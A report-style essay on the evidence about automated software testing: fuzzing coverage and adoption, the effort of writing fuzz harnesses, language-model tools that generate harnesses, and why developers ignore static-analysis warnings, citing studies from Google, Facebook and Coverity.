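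GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives several examples of code that fuzzers never reached. In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a widely used media framework that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and fuzzers reached 93% of the code in the compression library bzip2.

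In another case, OSS-Fuzz tested Poppler, the library that Ubuntu's document viewer uses to display PDF files, but not DjVuLibre, which comes with the same viewer and handles DjVu files. The researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague turned it into an attack that works when the victim opens a malicious file.

A fuzzer can run faulty code many times without triggering the bug. In one of GitHub's examples, the fuzzer ran a web server function 1,910 times without a failure, because the function divides by zero only if one field in the request is exactly 4,312. Some bugs appear only with very large inputs or long runs, which fuzzers usually limit so that they can try more cases. One bug in libxml2 requires an input of more than two gigabytes. An attack on a bug in Poppler took 12 hours to run, while fuzzers typically allow each input a few milliseconds.

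The GStreamer vulnerabilities are partly evidence that GStreamer's developers were underusing fuzzing, not a win for manual testing. As GitHub notes elsewhere, the researcher also built a custom generator of MP4 video files for the project, so a skilled person was using better automation than GStreamer had.

Faults in design and business logic are a more basic problem. Suppose an online shop lets customers use a single-use discount code twice. Nothing crashes, so an ordinary fuzzer could trigger the fault thousands of times without reporting it. Some engineers in the NaNofuzz trial mentioned this limitation, and one said Jest made more sense for testing the exact behaviour they cared about.

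Developers can partly solve this by writing rules into the test. In one fuzz test from the blockchain project Babylon, the fuzzer sends random data to a decoder. If the decoder accepts the data, the test checks that a certain number in the result is 0 or 1 and reports a failure if it isn't. The fuzzer can then catch wrong answers as well as crashes, but only if developers know what the right answers are and remember to write the rule.

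### Static analysers on known vulnerabilities

Static analysers can check code that a fuzzer never reaches. Researchers can measure how much these analysers miss by running them on old versions of software that contain vulnerabilities developers found later.

In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested three widely used analysers (CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep) on 20,000 code snapshots from 1,116 open-source C and C++ projects. Half of the snapshots contained a known vulnerability, and half came from just after a fix. They counted a snapshot as flagged if the tool gave at least one relevant warning anywhere in the files the fix changed.

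| Analyser | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

An analyser that detected the vulnerability itself would flag the code before the fix but not after it. Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged vulnerable code noticeably more often than fixed code, and it still missed about 90% of the vulnerable snapshots. CodeQL flagged almost three times as many vulnerable snapshots in 2026 as in 2021, but its warnings on fixed code rose just as much.

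These detection rates are generous, because a warning about something else in the same file also counts as a detection. Tang and colleagues looked more closely at a few projects where a tool's score had fallen sharply. In those projects, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings were on a line that the fix had changed. They chose these cases for their extreme scores, so the proportions may not be typical.

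The warnings on fixed code aren't necessarily false positives either, since repaired code can contain other faults. Some of the misses come from analyses that did not run properly. In 79% of the Semgrep cases, the tool logged parsing problems or time-outs but still reported success. A careful user may therefore be able to get better results than these.

Earlier results were also poor. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested analysers on real vulnerabilities in C programs. According to Tang and colleagues, the tools missed 47% to 80% of the 192 vulnerabilities, and those in an earlier study of Java missed 70.9%.

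Tests like these probably understate the value of static analysis. If a developer runs an analyser and fixes a fault it finds before release, that fault never becomes a known vulnerability, so the vulnerabilities left for researchers to study include a disproportionate share that analysers can't detect. These studies also don't show how many of the same vulnerabilities a person would find in an hour with the code, and the original developers and reviewers had missed them too.

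Even so, there is little evidence that static analysis is effective at finding serious vulnerabilities. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviews 246 analysers built for security, of which only about 29 (11.8%) are reported to have found even one vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. Nearly all the evaluations used custom benchmarks, which makes the tools hard to compare. Most of the analysers look for low-level coding mistakes, while insecure design and misconfiguration remain understudied. So static analysis doesn't fill the gap that fuzzers leave in finding design faults.

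### How many projects use fuzzing?

The programming language Go is useful for studying the adoption of fuzzing because its developers removed some of the usual obstacles. In March 2022, they added fuzzing to the language's standard tools and made fuzz tests look much like unit tests, the ordinary tests in which a programmer chooses the inputs.

In *Exploring the Adoption of Fuzz Testing in Open-Source Software* (2024), Nourry, Kondo and colleagues counted how many Go projects on GitHub used fuzz testing. They kept the 20% of projects with the most recorded changes, to exclude toy projects, and removed duplicates. Of the remaining 11,341 projects, 406 (3.58%) contained at least one fuzz test.

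Even the projects with fuzz tests used them sparingly. The median project had 2 fuzz tests and 207 other tests. A median of 2 people per project had worked on fuzz tests, compared with 32 on other tests. The ten projects with the most fuzz tests, half of them blockchain networks, had about 29% of the total.

The 3.58% figure leaves out some fuzzing. Nourry and colleagues counted only tests written with Go's built-in fuzzing feature and stored in the project itself, but developers can keep their harnesses elsewhere. One of the ten heaviest users is a separate repository that fuzzes other projects. If those projects have no fuzz tests of their own, they count as non-users.

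The count also captures only the lowest of the four levels of use, having the tool installed. Other figures measure different levels in different groups:

| Figure | Who was sampled | Level of use |
|---|---|---|
| 3.58% of projects have a built-in fuzz test (March 2024) | 11,341 larger open-source Go projects | Installed |
| 1,000 projects covered (May 2025) | Open-source projects that joined OSS-Fuzz | Mostly running |
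| 20% fuzz as part of their workflow (2025) | 44 practitioners in the survey by Wolff and colleagues | Running, by their own account |
| About 78% of reported bugs fixed (2016–2020) | 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs in 316 projects | Acted on |

These figures are compatible. OSS-Fuzz accepts projects that are widely used or critical to global computing infrastructure, and most of the Go projects are neither. OSS-Fuzz has also grown, from just over 300 projects at the time of Ding and Le Goues's study to more than 1,300 by GitHub's more recent count. But enrollment doesn't guarantee testing, because some projects fail to build.

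The last row suggests that developers usually act on a fuzzer's reports when they can reproduce the problem. Ding and Le Goues found that 86% of flaky bugs remained unfixed, compared with 12% of other bugs. Leaving a flaky bug unfixed may be reasonable, since the fault may not be in the developers' software.

### Is low use the same as underuse?

Low adoption is underuse only if the projects without fuzz tests would get better results by fuzzing. Nourry and colleagues did not check this by fuzzing the remaining 10,935 projects, but they did look at where developers used fuzz tests. Most projects with fuzz tests were blockchain or network-infrastructure projects, where a failure can be very expensive. In the projects they examined closely, the tests covered functions such as decoders, database queries and key generation. This looks more like selective use than neglect, as Nourry and colleagues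 suggest.

They also found signs of real underuse. In five randomly chosen projects outside those fields, developers had fuzzed fewer of their most important functions. Zoekt, a program for searching source code, has very few fuzz tests, even though many of its functions parse and handle data and so suit fuzzing well. Five projects are too few to show how common this is. Go prevents most of the memory errors behind the more serious OSS-Fuzz finds, so a fuzz test is probably less useful in Go than in C or C++.

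The case that automated testing is better but underused is strongest for C and C++ code that reads files or messages from outside. Fuzzers have found serious faults in such code even after audits, and GStreamer had been enrolled in a fuzzing programme for seven years with four-fifths of its code still untested. Go projects that parse untrusted data plausibly underuse automated testing too, but nobody has measured what they lose. AI agents that write harnesses could strengthen the case for all three languages by reducing the work of set-up.

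Static analysis hasn't been shown to be better at finding vulnerabilities, so a team that doesn't use it for this purpose isn't clearly making a mistake. It may still be worth running to catch ordinary coding errors. The evidence also doesn't show that automation is better at finding design faults or establishing whether a particular important program is secure. Both jobs still depend heavily on people who understand what the software is supposed to do.

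## How much skill and work does it take to run a fuzzer?

Fuzzing more of a project like GStreamer requires writing more harnesses, which takes time and specialised knowledge. In the few studies of beginners trying this, most got stuck. But trained teams have done it quickly, and by 2026 language models could do most of the work for well-known open-source libraries.

### A campaign on an image decoder

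Suppose a developer wants to fuzz a small C library that opens pictures in an invented format. Each file starts with a four-byte signature that identifies the format, followed by the width, the height, a checksum of the rest of the file, and one byte per pixel. The library multiplies width by height to decide how much memory to reserve, then paints the whole picture white before reading any pixels.

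The multiplication has a bug. Its result has to fit in 32 bits, so it starts again from zero when it reaches 4,294,967,296. A picture 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, but the library reserves only 65,536 and then writes far past the end of that memory.

The developer first chooses which function to test, which takes some knowledge of how outsiders could attack the software. In an image library, the best choice is the function that decodes a whole file, because anyone who sends the user a picture controls its input. If the developer instead picks the internal function that paints the picture, the fuzzer may pass it sizes that the library would never let through, and the resulting crashes would be no use to an attacker. Some software is also hard to test one part at a time. Nourry and colleagues explain in their study of failed builds that each piece of code under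 test must compile and run without the rest, so developers of tightly interconnected programs first have to find a way to separate it.

Next, the developer compiles the library with instrumentation, extra code that records which parts of the program each input reaches, and turns on a sanitizer, which makes the program crash if it writes past the reserved memory. This step requires familiarity with compilers, the project's build scripts and the other libraries the project depends on. The popular fuzzer libFuzzer also needs a matching version of the Clang compiler, according to the guide from LLVM, the project that maintains both.

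The build often fails. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 60% of developers said fuzzing had broken their project's build. A build can also succeed but leave the library without instrumentation, so the fuzzer gets no information about which parts of the code its inputs reach.

The developer then writes the harness. For libFuzzer, a minimal one might look like this:

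```cpp
extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  Image *img = decode_image(data, size);
  if (img) free_image(img);
  return 0;
}
```

libFuzzer calls this function over and over, each time with a new string of bytes. The harness passes the bytes to the decoder and, if it gets a picture back, releases the memory. If the developer forgets to release it, the fuzzer will eventually report a memory problem that comes from the harness, not the library.

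Harnesses for real software are longer. The security-teaching site pwn.college puts the ones in its real-world exercises at 30 to 200 lines and recommends that students be comfortable reading C++. The main difficulty is knowing which functions to call, in what order and with what settings. Lyu and colleagues describe a harness for zlib, a compression library, that starts a compression stream and compresses some data. It compiles and runs, but it never attaches the optional file header, so no input reaches the code that handles headers. Changing the input can't fix this, because attaching a header requires another function call. To reach that code, the developer would have to start the stream in the right mode, attach the header before compressing anything, and keep the header's memory valid until the end.

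A fuzzer also works better with seed inputs, a few valid files that it can alter. Without a valid picture, a fuzzer testing an image decoder has to guess the four-byte signature. If the decoder compares all four bytes at once, a random guess succeeds once in 4.3 billion tries, or about once in 50 days at 1,000 tries a second. If the decoder checks one byte at a time, the coverage shows when the first byte is right, and the fuzzer can move on to the next. It then needs only about a thousand tries, provided each one changes the right byte.

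In tests on 20 libraries, Lyu and colleagues found that adding seeds collected by their system raised the number of branches reached in five hours by 20% (a branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision). Fuzzers can also use a dictionary, a list of words and values that often appear in valid inputs, but the benefit depends on its contents. The dictionaries their system collected raised coverage by 12%, while the ones already in OSS-Fuzz lowered it by 2%.

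Almost any change to a picture makes its checksum wrong, so the decoder rejects the altered file before it reaches the faulty multiplication. The developer has to notice this and either correct the checksum in the harness or build a version of the library that skips the check. Görz and colleagues warn that such a project can look healthy because the seeds alone might reach 80% of the code, even though the fuzzer can't produce any new input that gets past the check.

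Now the fuzzer can run for hours or days. The guide to AFL++, another popular fuzzer, warns that the processor will run hot and that the program under test may use gigabytes of memory or fill the disk with junk files. Meanwhile, the developer watches coverage, the share of the code that the inputs have reached. When coverage stops rising, the fuzzer may have reached all the code the harness allows, or it may be stuck at an obstacle such as the checksum. To find out which, the developer has to read the code that the fuzzer hasn't reached.

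Coverage figures can also mislead. Görz and colleagues describe a 255-line project whose coverage fell by 93% when its report started to include two outside libraries with 42,000 lines of code. Existing tools do little to show what a fuzzer is doing. In *Visualization Task Taxonomy to Understand the Fuzzing Internals*, Kummita, Miao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 practitioners and identified 120 kinds of analysis that a visual display could support, of which existing displays supported 10.

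Finally, the developer sorts the crashes. One bug can produce thousands of them, so a program usually groups those that happened at the same place in the code. Someone then has to find the cause. In our example, the crash report would point to the line that paints the picture white, but the mistake is in the multiplication before it.

Even telling whether the library or the harness is at fault can be hard. Lyu and colleagues describe a harness that a language model wrote for libaom, a video library. The harness let the fuzzer choose between two image formats but always reserved only enough memory for the smaller one. When the fuzzer chose the larger format, libaom read past the end of the memory, several function calls deep in its own code. The crash looked like a bug in libaom, and the tool that generated the harness reported it as one. A person would have needed to know how each format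 arranges its pixels to see the mistake.

### How beginners and experienced users fared

*A Qualitative Usability Evaluation of the Clang Static Analyzer and libFuzzer* (Plöger, Meier and Smith, 2021) studied both tools with 32 master's students in computer science and six people who compete in hacking contests. The participants had severe problems getting libFuzzer to run, but most ran the static analyser without significant trouble. This difference makes sense because a static analyser needs no harness or seeds, though its warnings still need triage.

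*A Usability Evaluation of AFL and libFuzzer with CS Students* (Plöger, Meier and Smith, 2023), a larger study, compared libFuzzer with AFL, the predecessor of AFL++. The 47 students worked for up to 20 hours each. Only 17 (36%) finished all the tasks, and even they found some of the steps complex and confusing. The other 30 may still have got a fuzzer running. AFL did better than libFuzzer overall.

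Plöger (2024), in *On the Usability of Coverage-Based Fuzzing of C/C++ Programs*, repeated this study with freelance developers and reports that the replication strengthened the results for both fuzzers, so the difficulties probably don't come only from students' inexperience. Plöger also tested whether people do better when they fuzz code they wrote themselves, and found no evidence of a practical difference. This weakly suggests that the fuzzers caused more of the trouble than the unfamiliar code did.

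Beginners can do much better with training and support. In the US Cyber Command experiment, one team working breadth-first wrote about two and a half harnesses per person per day. Its members had training, more experienced colleagues to turn to and the freedom to skip difficult programs. A developer who works alone and has to fuzz one particular program has none of these advantages.

The student studies mostly measure how much work a first attempt takes. They can't show how fast that work shrinks with practice, or how much it would help to copy a colleague's harness. They are also weak evidence of how long people would persist in ordinary work, because the students have assigned tasks and time set aside for them, and a developer with a deadline might give up after an afternoon.

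Experienced users have problems too. Zhao, Guo and colleagues interviewed 18 fuzzer users from a range of fields about their workflows, frustrations and expectations. The researchers report critical usability gaps and argue that better tools could reduce manual effort and fit more easily into real work. An earlier study led by Nourry analysed 829 reported issues and surveyed developers. Nourry and colleagues write in later work that the most common problems it found concerned builds.

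We can learn little from either study about people who gave up. Somebody who failed to compile a fuzzer and went back to ordinary tests is unlikely to volunteer for an interview as a fuzzing user, and may never have reported the problem. Suppose 100 developers try a fuzzer, 70 give up at the build, and the other 30 get it working but find the crashes hard to sort. Interviews with those 30 would suggest that sorting crashes is the main difficulty, even though more than twice as many people gave up at the build. The survey of issues has less of this problem, but it still depends on people reporting their difficulties.

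Plöger writes that small and medium-sized companies in particular don't use fuzzing, and that the reasons remain unexplored. Researchers would need to find developers who abandoned a fuzzer or decided against trying one, and ask them why and what they had expected to gain. A company that expects to find few useful bugs may not think even two hours of set-up worthwhile.

### Keeping a fuzzer working

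A fuzzer that works today can stop working when the software changes. Nourry and colleagues analysed more than 1.2 million build logs from OSS-Fuzz and found that 5% of builds failed in the median project. Lyu and colleagues cite a count by Nourry's team of 91,240 failures in 968,922 builds, or 9.4% overall. The overall rate may be higher than the median because a few projects did much worse than the rest, as nobody actively maintained their fuzzing builds.

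Nourry and colleagues found that 80% of the failures ended within a day. They read 677 of the failure logs and identified 25 root causes, several of which could affect any software build. These figures suggest that upkeep is a modest burden for most OSS-Fuzz projects. It could be heavier for a company that runs its own fuzzer, because it would not have the OSS-Fuzz team to repair some of the failures.

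A harness that still runs but tests less and less of the code is harder to notice than a complete build failure. Görz and colleagues looked for this problem in 9,609 harness versions from 342 C and C++ projects between 2016 and 2024. On average, coverage fell only slightly when developers left a harness alone. The number of bugs found per changed line of code also stayed fairly stable after an initial burst. But about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update.

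In one bad case, the encryption library OpenSSL stopped compiling in the fuzzing build of curl, a file-transfer program, at the end of 2022. The build continued because some of the harnesses still worked. As a result, curl's fuzzing was ineffective for about a year, until the developers fixed the problem in early 2024.

Görz and colleagues also examined 322 cases, most of them large drops in coverage, to find out what had happened:

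| What they found | Cases | Had testing got worse? |
|---|---|---|
| The fuzzer's stored collection of inputs was very small or had shrunk sharply | 158 | Uncertain |
| The coverage report had started to include outside code | 47 | Not necessarily |
| New features, stricter checks, mistakes in a harness update and similar changes | 48 | Usually |
| Some harnesses no longer compiled | 27 | Yes |
| The report had started to count code that the compiler used to leave out | 23 | Not necessarily |
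| Measurement errors, deliberate removals and unclear cases | 19 | Varied |

The cases in the top row show how much investigation a falling number can require. The number of stored inputs for one harness of the administration tool sudo fell from about 12,000 to 21. In projects with this problem, the coverage measurement had run out of time or memory, but OSS-Fuzz still reported it as successful. Görz and colleagues have since worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to make these errors visible. Before that, a developer could easily have wasted hours looking for a fault in the harness, or assumed that the measurement was wrong when fuzzing had really stopped working effectively.

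These averages leave out harnesses that had stopped compiling. About 18% of the daily coverage reports for the 342 projects were missing, mostly because of broken builds. The sample also favours mature projects, which change slowly. A young product with frequent new features would probably need more upkeep. Time spent on upkeep, like time spent on triage, reduces the saving from automation.

Some harnesses have faults even while they run normally. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 586 harnesses in use at 70 OSS-Fuzz projects. They found 53 violations of their quality rules, such as leaked memory or library calls in the wrong order, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 45 of them. Repairing the harnesses exposed two bugs in the libraries, including one in OpenSSL that was more than 25 years old. The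 audit suggests that people often don't notice faulty harnesses, even at projects committed to fuzzing.

### Services and built-in support

OSS-Fuzz removes much of the routine work. Google provides the computers, builds each project at least daily by default, runs the fuzzers, and files a report when they find a problem. If a project opts in, OSS-Fuzz also fuzzes every proposed code change, for ten minutes by default.

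To join OSS-Fuzz, a project still has to write its own harnesses and supply three files described by Nourry and colleagues. One lists the project's contacts, fuzzers and sanitizers, another defines the environment in which the software compiles, and the last contains the build commands. OSS-Fuzz saves money and running time, but it leaves the project with much of the work that beginners find hardest. It may also make some build failures harder to diagnose, because they happen on somebody else's machines. Görz and colleagues found that only about a third of projects had more than 50% coverage, although Google offers payments for reaching that level. The service also doesn't help companies with private code.

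A fuzzer built into a programming language can reduce the set-up further. A developer can use Go's built-in fuzzer to test a function that takes a number and some text by giving one example, such as 5 and "hello", and writing a rule that the result must obey. The fuzzer then generates more numbers and text, so the developer doesn't have to convert raw bytes into the right types.

Go's built-in fuzzer is easy to start, yet few of the larger Go projects had a test that used it two years after it arrived. This is some evidence that set-up isn't the main reason people don't fuzz. It isn't conclusive, since a Go developer still has to choose a function to test and think of a rule to check, and many Go projects may have little to gain. But making a fuzzer easy to start hasn't been enough to make fuzzing common.

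### Harnesses written by language models

Language models can take over the work that OSS-Fuzz and Go leave to the developer. The first tools to use them wrote harnesses but left people to prepare the build, seeds and configuration. When Lyu and colleagues set up four of these tools for new libraries, preparation took an average of 5 to 12 hours per library. They developed FuzzAgent to do this work too. It uses several cooperating agents, programs in which a language model can search the web, run commands and act on the results. The agents build the library, write and run harnesses, look for code the harnesses haven't reached, and judge the crashes.

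Lyu and colleagues tested FuzzAgent and the earlier tools on 20 C and C++ libraries, with five 24-hour runs for each:

| Tool | Manual set-up per new library | Harness attempts that passed the tool's checks | Attempts that reached new code | Reported bugs that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | about 5 hours | not given | not given | not given |
| PromptFuzz | about 8 hours | 12.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 89 |
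| PromeFuzz | about 12 hours | 27.6% | 21.0% | 1 of 316 |
| ProteusFuzz | about 12 hours | 20.6% | 14.5% | 4 of 439 |
| FuzzAgent | none | 59.8% | 54.0% | 102 of 128 |

Passing the checks means more than compiling, and each tool has its own checks, so the rates in that column are only roughly comparable. The last column matters more to the user. If each report took ten minutes to triage, a developer using PromeFuzz would spend over 52 hours on triage for each real bug, several times as long as the set-up takes. With FuzzAgent, it would take about 13 minutes.

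FuzzAgent also reached 45% more branches than the harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, with language-model fees averaging $3.17 per library. The libraries' developers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one, coverage rose by another 18%. The newer model also identified 14 of 20 earlier false positives as faults in the harness.

This is strong evidence that lack of skill no longer has to prevent anyone from fuzzing libraries like these. The main doubt is how far it extends to other software. FuzzAgent looks online for build instructions and sample inputs, and well-known libraries such as OpenSSL and curl have plenty of both. The language model may even have seen their existing harnesses during training. Much less of this material is available for a company's private code. The researchers who developed FuzzAgent also ran the comparison,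 and they checked the 128 reported bugs by hand, which takes knowledge that a beginner lacks.

Sheng and colleagues tried to reduce that checking by testing each harness before fuzzing starts. Their system, QuartetFuzz, writes a harness, identifies possible mistakes in it, and creates inputs to expose them. Its coverage was equivalent, to within two percentage points, to that of 100 human-written harnesses that had passed the audit.

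The system then produced 42 bug reports for 23 open-source projects. Developers fixed or confirmed 29 of them and rejected 2. Sheng and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 4.8%, but they count none of the 11 undecided reports as false. If developers rejected all 11, the rate would be 31%, still far below the 94% or more that Lyu and colleagues measured for the earlier tools.

*Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) reports similar results for Java, where generated harnesses found several previously unknown bugs in mature libraries during 12-hour runs. The researchers also wanted to compare their system with OSS-Fuzz-Gen, but they couldn't get OSS-Fuzz-Gen to produce working Java harnesses, even after several attempts to repair it. Even specialists can evidently have trouble getting tools that are meant to remove the set-up work running.

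Better tools may also have to overcome the reputation of earlier ones. Sheng and colleagues contacted the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-generated harnesses and bug reports, and 29 never replied. The others ranged from receptive to flatly opposed, and their main concern was whether they could trust the reports. They had already received many crash reports from automated fuzzing that looked like bugs in their libraries but came from faulty harnesses. A maintainer who has lost days to such reports may reasonably refuse more, even from a tool that is usually right.

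## Why do developers ignore static-analysis warnings?

Static analysers are easier to start using than fuzzers, but somebody has to triage their warnings, and many developers never do. A large part of the reason is that too many warnings are false. Developers also ignore true warnings that reach them at a bad time, that they don't understand, or that aren't worth fixing.

### Why most warnings can be false

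Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a certain mistake could occur, and 1% of them are faulty. A tool flags 80% of the faulty places and 5% of the sound ones, so it correctly flags 80 of the 100 faults but also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound places. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is 80 out of 575, or 14%. At 10 minutes a warning, reviewing them all takes almost 96 hours, or about 72 minutes for each fault found.

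If *p* is the share of places that are faulty, *d* the share of faulty places the tool flags and *f* the share of sound places it flags, then

precision = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

and the triage time per true fault is the time per report divided by the precision. Changing one number at a time shows what helps most:

| Change to the example | True reports | False reports | Precision | Minutes per true fault |
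|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 495 | 14% | 72 |
| The tool flags every faulty place | 100 | 495 | 17% | 60 |
| 2% of places are faulty | 160 | 490 | 25% | 41 |
| The tool flags 2.5% of sound places | 80 | 248 | 24% | 41 |
| Each report takes 5 minutes | 80 | 495 | 14% | 36 |
| The tool flags 1% of sound places | 80 | 99 | 45% | 22 |

Halving the time developers spend on each report helps slightly more than halving the false alarms, so clearer warnings can help as much as more accurate ones. Catching every bug helps least. But to reach 80% precision, the tool would have to be far more accurate, because it could flag only one in 500 of the places where the code has no bug.

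These invented numbers are close to some real ones. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 warnings from the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Of these, 328 (76%) were false. Five developers and reviewers told them that checking a warning takes about 10 minutes, and that a second person rechecks every warning the first judges false. Finding each true fault therefore takes about 72 minutes, which is coincidentally the same as in the example. Du and colleagues had also discarded many records with missing code. With those included, more than 90% of the warnings were false. At 90%, finding each true fault would take over three hours.

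Seventy-two minutes is worth spending on a fault that would let an attacker in, but not on one with no effect. Many true warnings concern harmless code, as Ayewah and colleagues found with FindBugs. A detection rate of 80% is also a high estimate, because static analysers miss many known vulnerabilities. So a developer who ignores a long list of warnings may be making a reasonable choice, in which case ignoring them isn't disuse.

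### What developers complain about

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each and watched most of them use a tool. All 20 thought static analysis was worthwhile, but most also had complaints:

| Topic | Developers with something good to say | Developers with something bad to say |
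|---|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 10 | 19 |
| Customising the tool | 3 | 17 |
| Fit with their workflow | 7 | 15 |
| The tool's output, including false positives | 7 | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 7 | 9 |

Johnson and colleagues grouped false positives with other complaints about output, such as long, unstructured lists, so they give no separate count for false positives. Some developers said they would mind false positives less if the tool presented its results better.

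Nineteen of the 20 developers said that many tools don't give enough information about what is wrong, why it matters or what to do instead. Their most common complaint was that tools suggest no fix or a poor one. Many also disliked leaving their editor to read warnings or waiting for a slow analysis. One said, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it."

Most of the developers wanted to set a warning aside for later, but many tools only let them turn it off, and one developer was afraid of forgetting to turn it back on. Teams also had no easy way to share a tool's settings.

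The table shows how many people raised each topic, not how much it discouraged them from using the tools. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees worked at one large company. All 20 had used these tools, so the interviews don't cover people who have never tried one.

*Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* (Umann and Porkoláb, 2025) reviews six studies of developers, including a larger survey with 375 respondents at Microsoft. In that survey, false positives came third among the things that made analysers hard to use, behind irrelevant checks that are on by default and badly written messages. An irrelevant check might enforce a naming rule that the team doesn't follow. Its warnings are accurate but still take time to triage.

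Missing too many faults ranked near the bottom of the Microsoft list, but users of security tools may feel differently. In another survey that Umann and Porkoláb discuss, those who changed their tool's settings switched checks on more often than off, which suggests that they would rather sort through extra warnings than miss a vulnerability.

### True warnings that users called false

Complaints about false positives can also be wrong. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes what Coverity, a company that sells a static analyser, learned from selling it to about 700 customers. Before a sale, a Coverity engineer would usually run the tool on the customer's code and soon afterwards go through the results with the customer's staff, often including the people who had written the code.

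Some programmers confidently rejected warnings about real faults. One wrongly insisted that C lets a program write one position past the end of an array. An array of ten items has positions 0 to 9, so writing to position 10 overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Another rejected a warning that some code could never run, arguing that a loop always runs at least once.

Bessey and colleagues say that programmers commonly label a report false when they don't understand it. Once more than about 30% of the reports are false, people can start to ignore the tool and then dismiss complicated true reports as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity therefore aimed for less than 20% false positives in its established checks.

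A tool can meet that target and still seem unreliable. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are false, and a programmer misunderstands a quarter of the 80 true ones and assumes they are false too. The programmer will count 40 false reports, which is twice the real number and well above the 30% at which problems start.

Triage time alone is unlikely to explain why developers give up on a tool when 30% of its reports are false. If each report takes 10 minutes to check, they spend about 14 minutes per true fault, a fifth of the time in the opening example. Developers who find even that too long must either place little value on most of the faults or no longer trust the tool.

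Coverity responded by dropping some analyses whose results were hard to explain, even though this meant missing real faults. For many years it didn't report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. These errors were not too difficult to find, but many users couldn't follow the explanation and might not have believed the reports.

Other customers understood the fault and didn't care. Some, when shown a serious memory error in important code, replied that the program would crash and somebody would call them. Companies with more than about 1,000 warnings usually recorded the existing ones and fixed only new ones. Bessey and colleagues consider this more rational than it seems, because changing code that nobody has touched for years may break it.

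Even a better tool could be unwelcome. One company had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors its tool reported, then upgraded to a new version that reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work.

These stories show ways a true warning can fail, but not how common each one is. They also come from the seller, which has a commercial reason to blame customers for rejecting its reports.

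### The same analysis at a different time

False positives don't seem to be the only reason developers ignore warnings. At Facebook, changing when the warnings arrived seems to have made a very large difference.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes Infer, an analyser that looks for memory errors and other faults. At first, Infer ran every night over all the code of Facebook's Android app. The Infer team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but almost none of those developers acted on them.

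The team then had Infer check each code change when a developer submitted it for review, so its warnings appeared among colleagues' comments. Developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported. A Facebook engineering post gives a similar rate of about 80%.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons for ignoring warnings. A warning about old code interrupts their current task, and they have to remember how that code works before they can judge the warning. A warning from the nightly list may also go to someone who knows little about the problem, especially if the person who caused it has left the company. In code review, the warning goes to the person who just wrote the code and is already discussing it.

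Twenty or thirty problems is a small sample, but chance can't explain such a large gap. It is harder to tell how much of the gap is due to timing, because the audience and the type of warning changed too. In code review, Infer normally reported only problems the new change had introduced, and reviewers could see its comments.

Precision may also have changed, because new code may well contain more faults than code that has already survived testing and use. In the opening example, lowering the share of faulty places from 1% to 0.5% would halve the precision, from 14% to 7%, with no change to the tool. Distefano and colleagues write that the false-positive rate was the same in both arrangements and that they thought it was below 20%, but they also say they don't make claims about such rates, because judging every report would take too long.

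In code review, Facebook counts a warning as acted on if the developer changes the code so that the warning disappears. The resulting fix rate doesn't measure precision. A developer who thinks a warning is wrong may still rewrite the line because that is quicker than arguing.

Even so, the result is good evidence that a low false-positive rate isn't enough. The team had reviewed the nightly results before assigning them, so it is unlikely that nearly all were false.

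Lists can still work for people whose job is to read them. Facebook's security engineers work partly from a searchable list of all the warnings from another analyser, Zoncolan. They tolerate more false positives than other developers do because a missed fault could expose users' private data. Engineers act on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports overall, and it has detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs.

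### Google's rules for a new check

Google's experience with FindBugs shows that good timing isn't enough either. In its third attempt to deploy the tool, Google showed warnings as comments in code review, and hundreds of engineers responded to them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) nevertheless counts this attempt as a failure, like the two before it. Google dropped it in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Developers had lost confidence in the warnings, and because each could adjust the settings, colleagues working on the same code saw different results.

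Sadowski and colleagues blame the loss of confidence on effective false positives, their term for warnings that lead to no positive action by the developer. They count a true warning that the developer doesn't understand, but not a mistaken one that prompts the developer to make the code more readable. This definition helps explain how FindBugs could lose developers' trust even though its analysis was rarely wrong in the Java release that Ayewah and colleagues reviewed.

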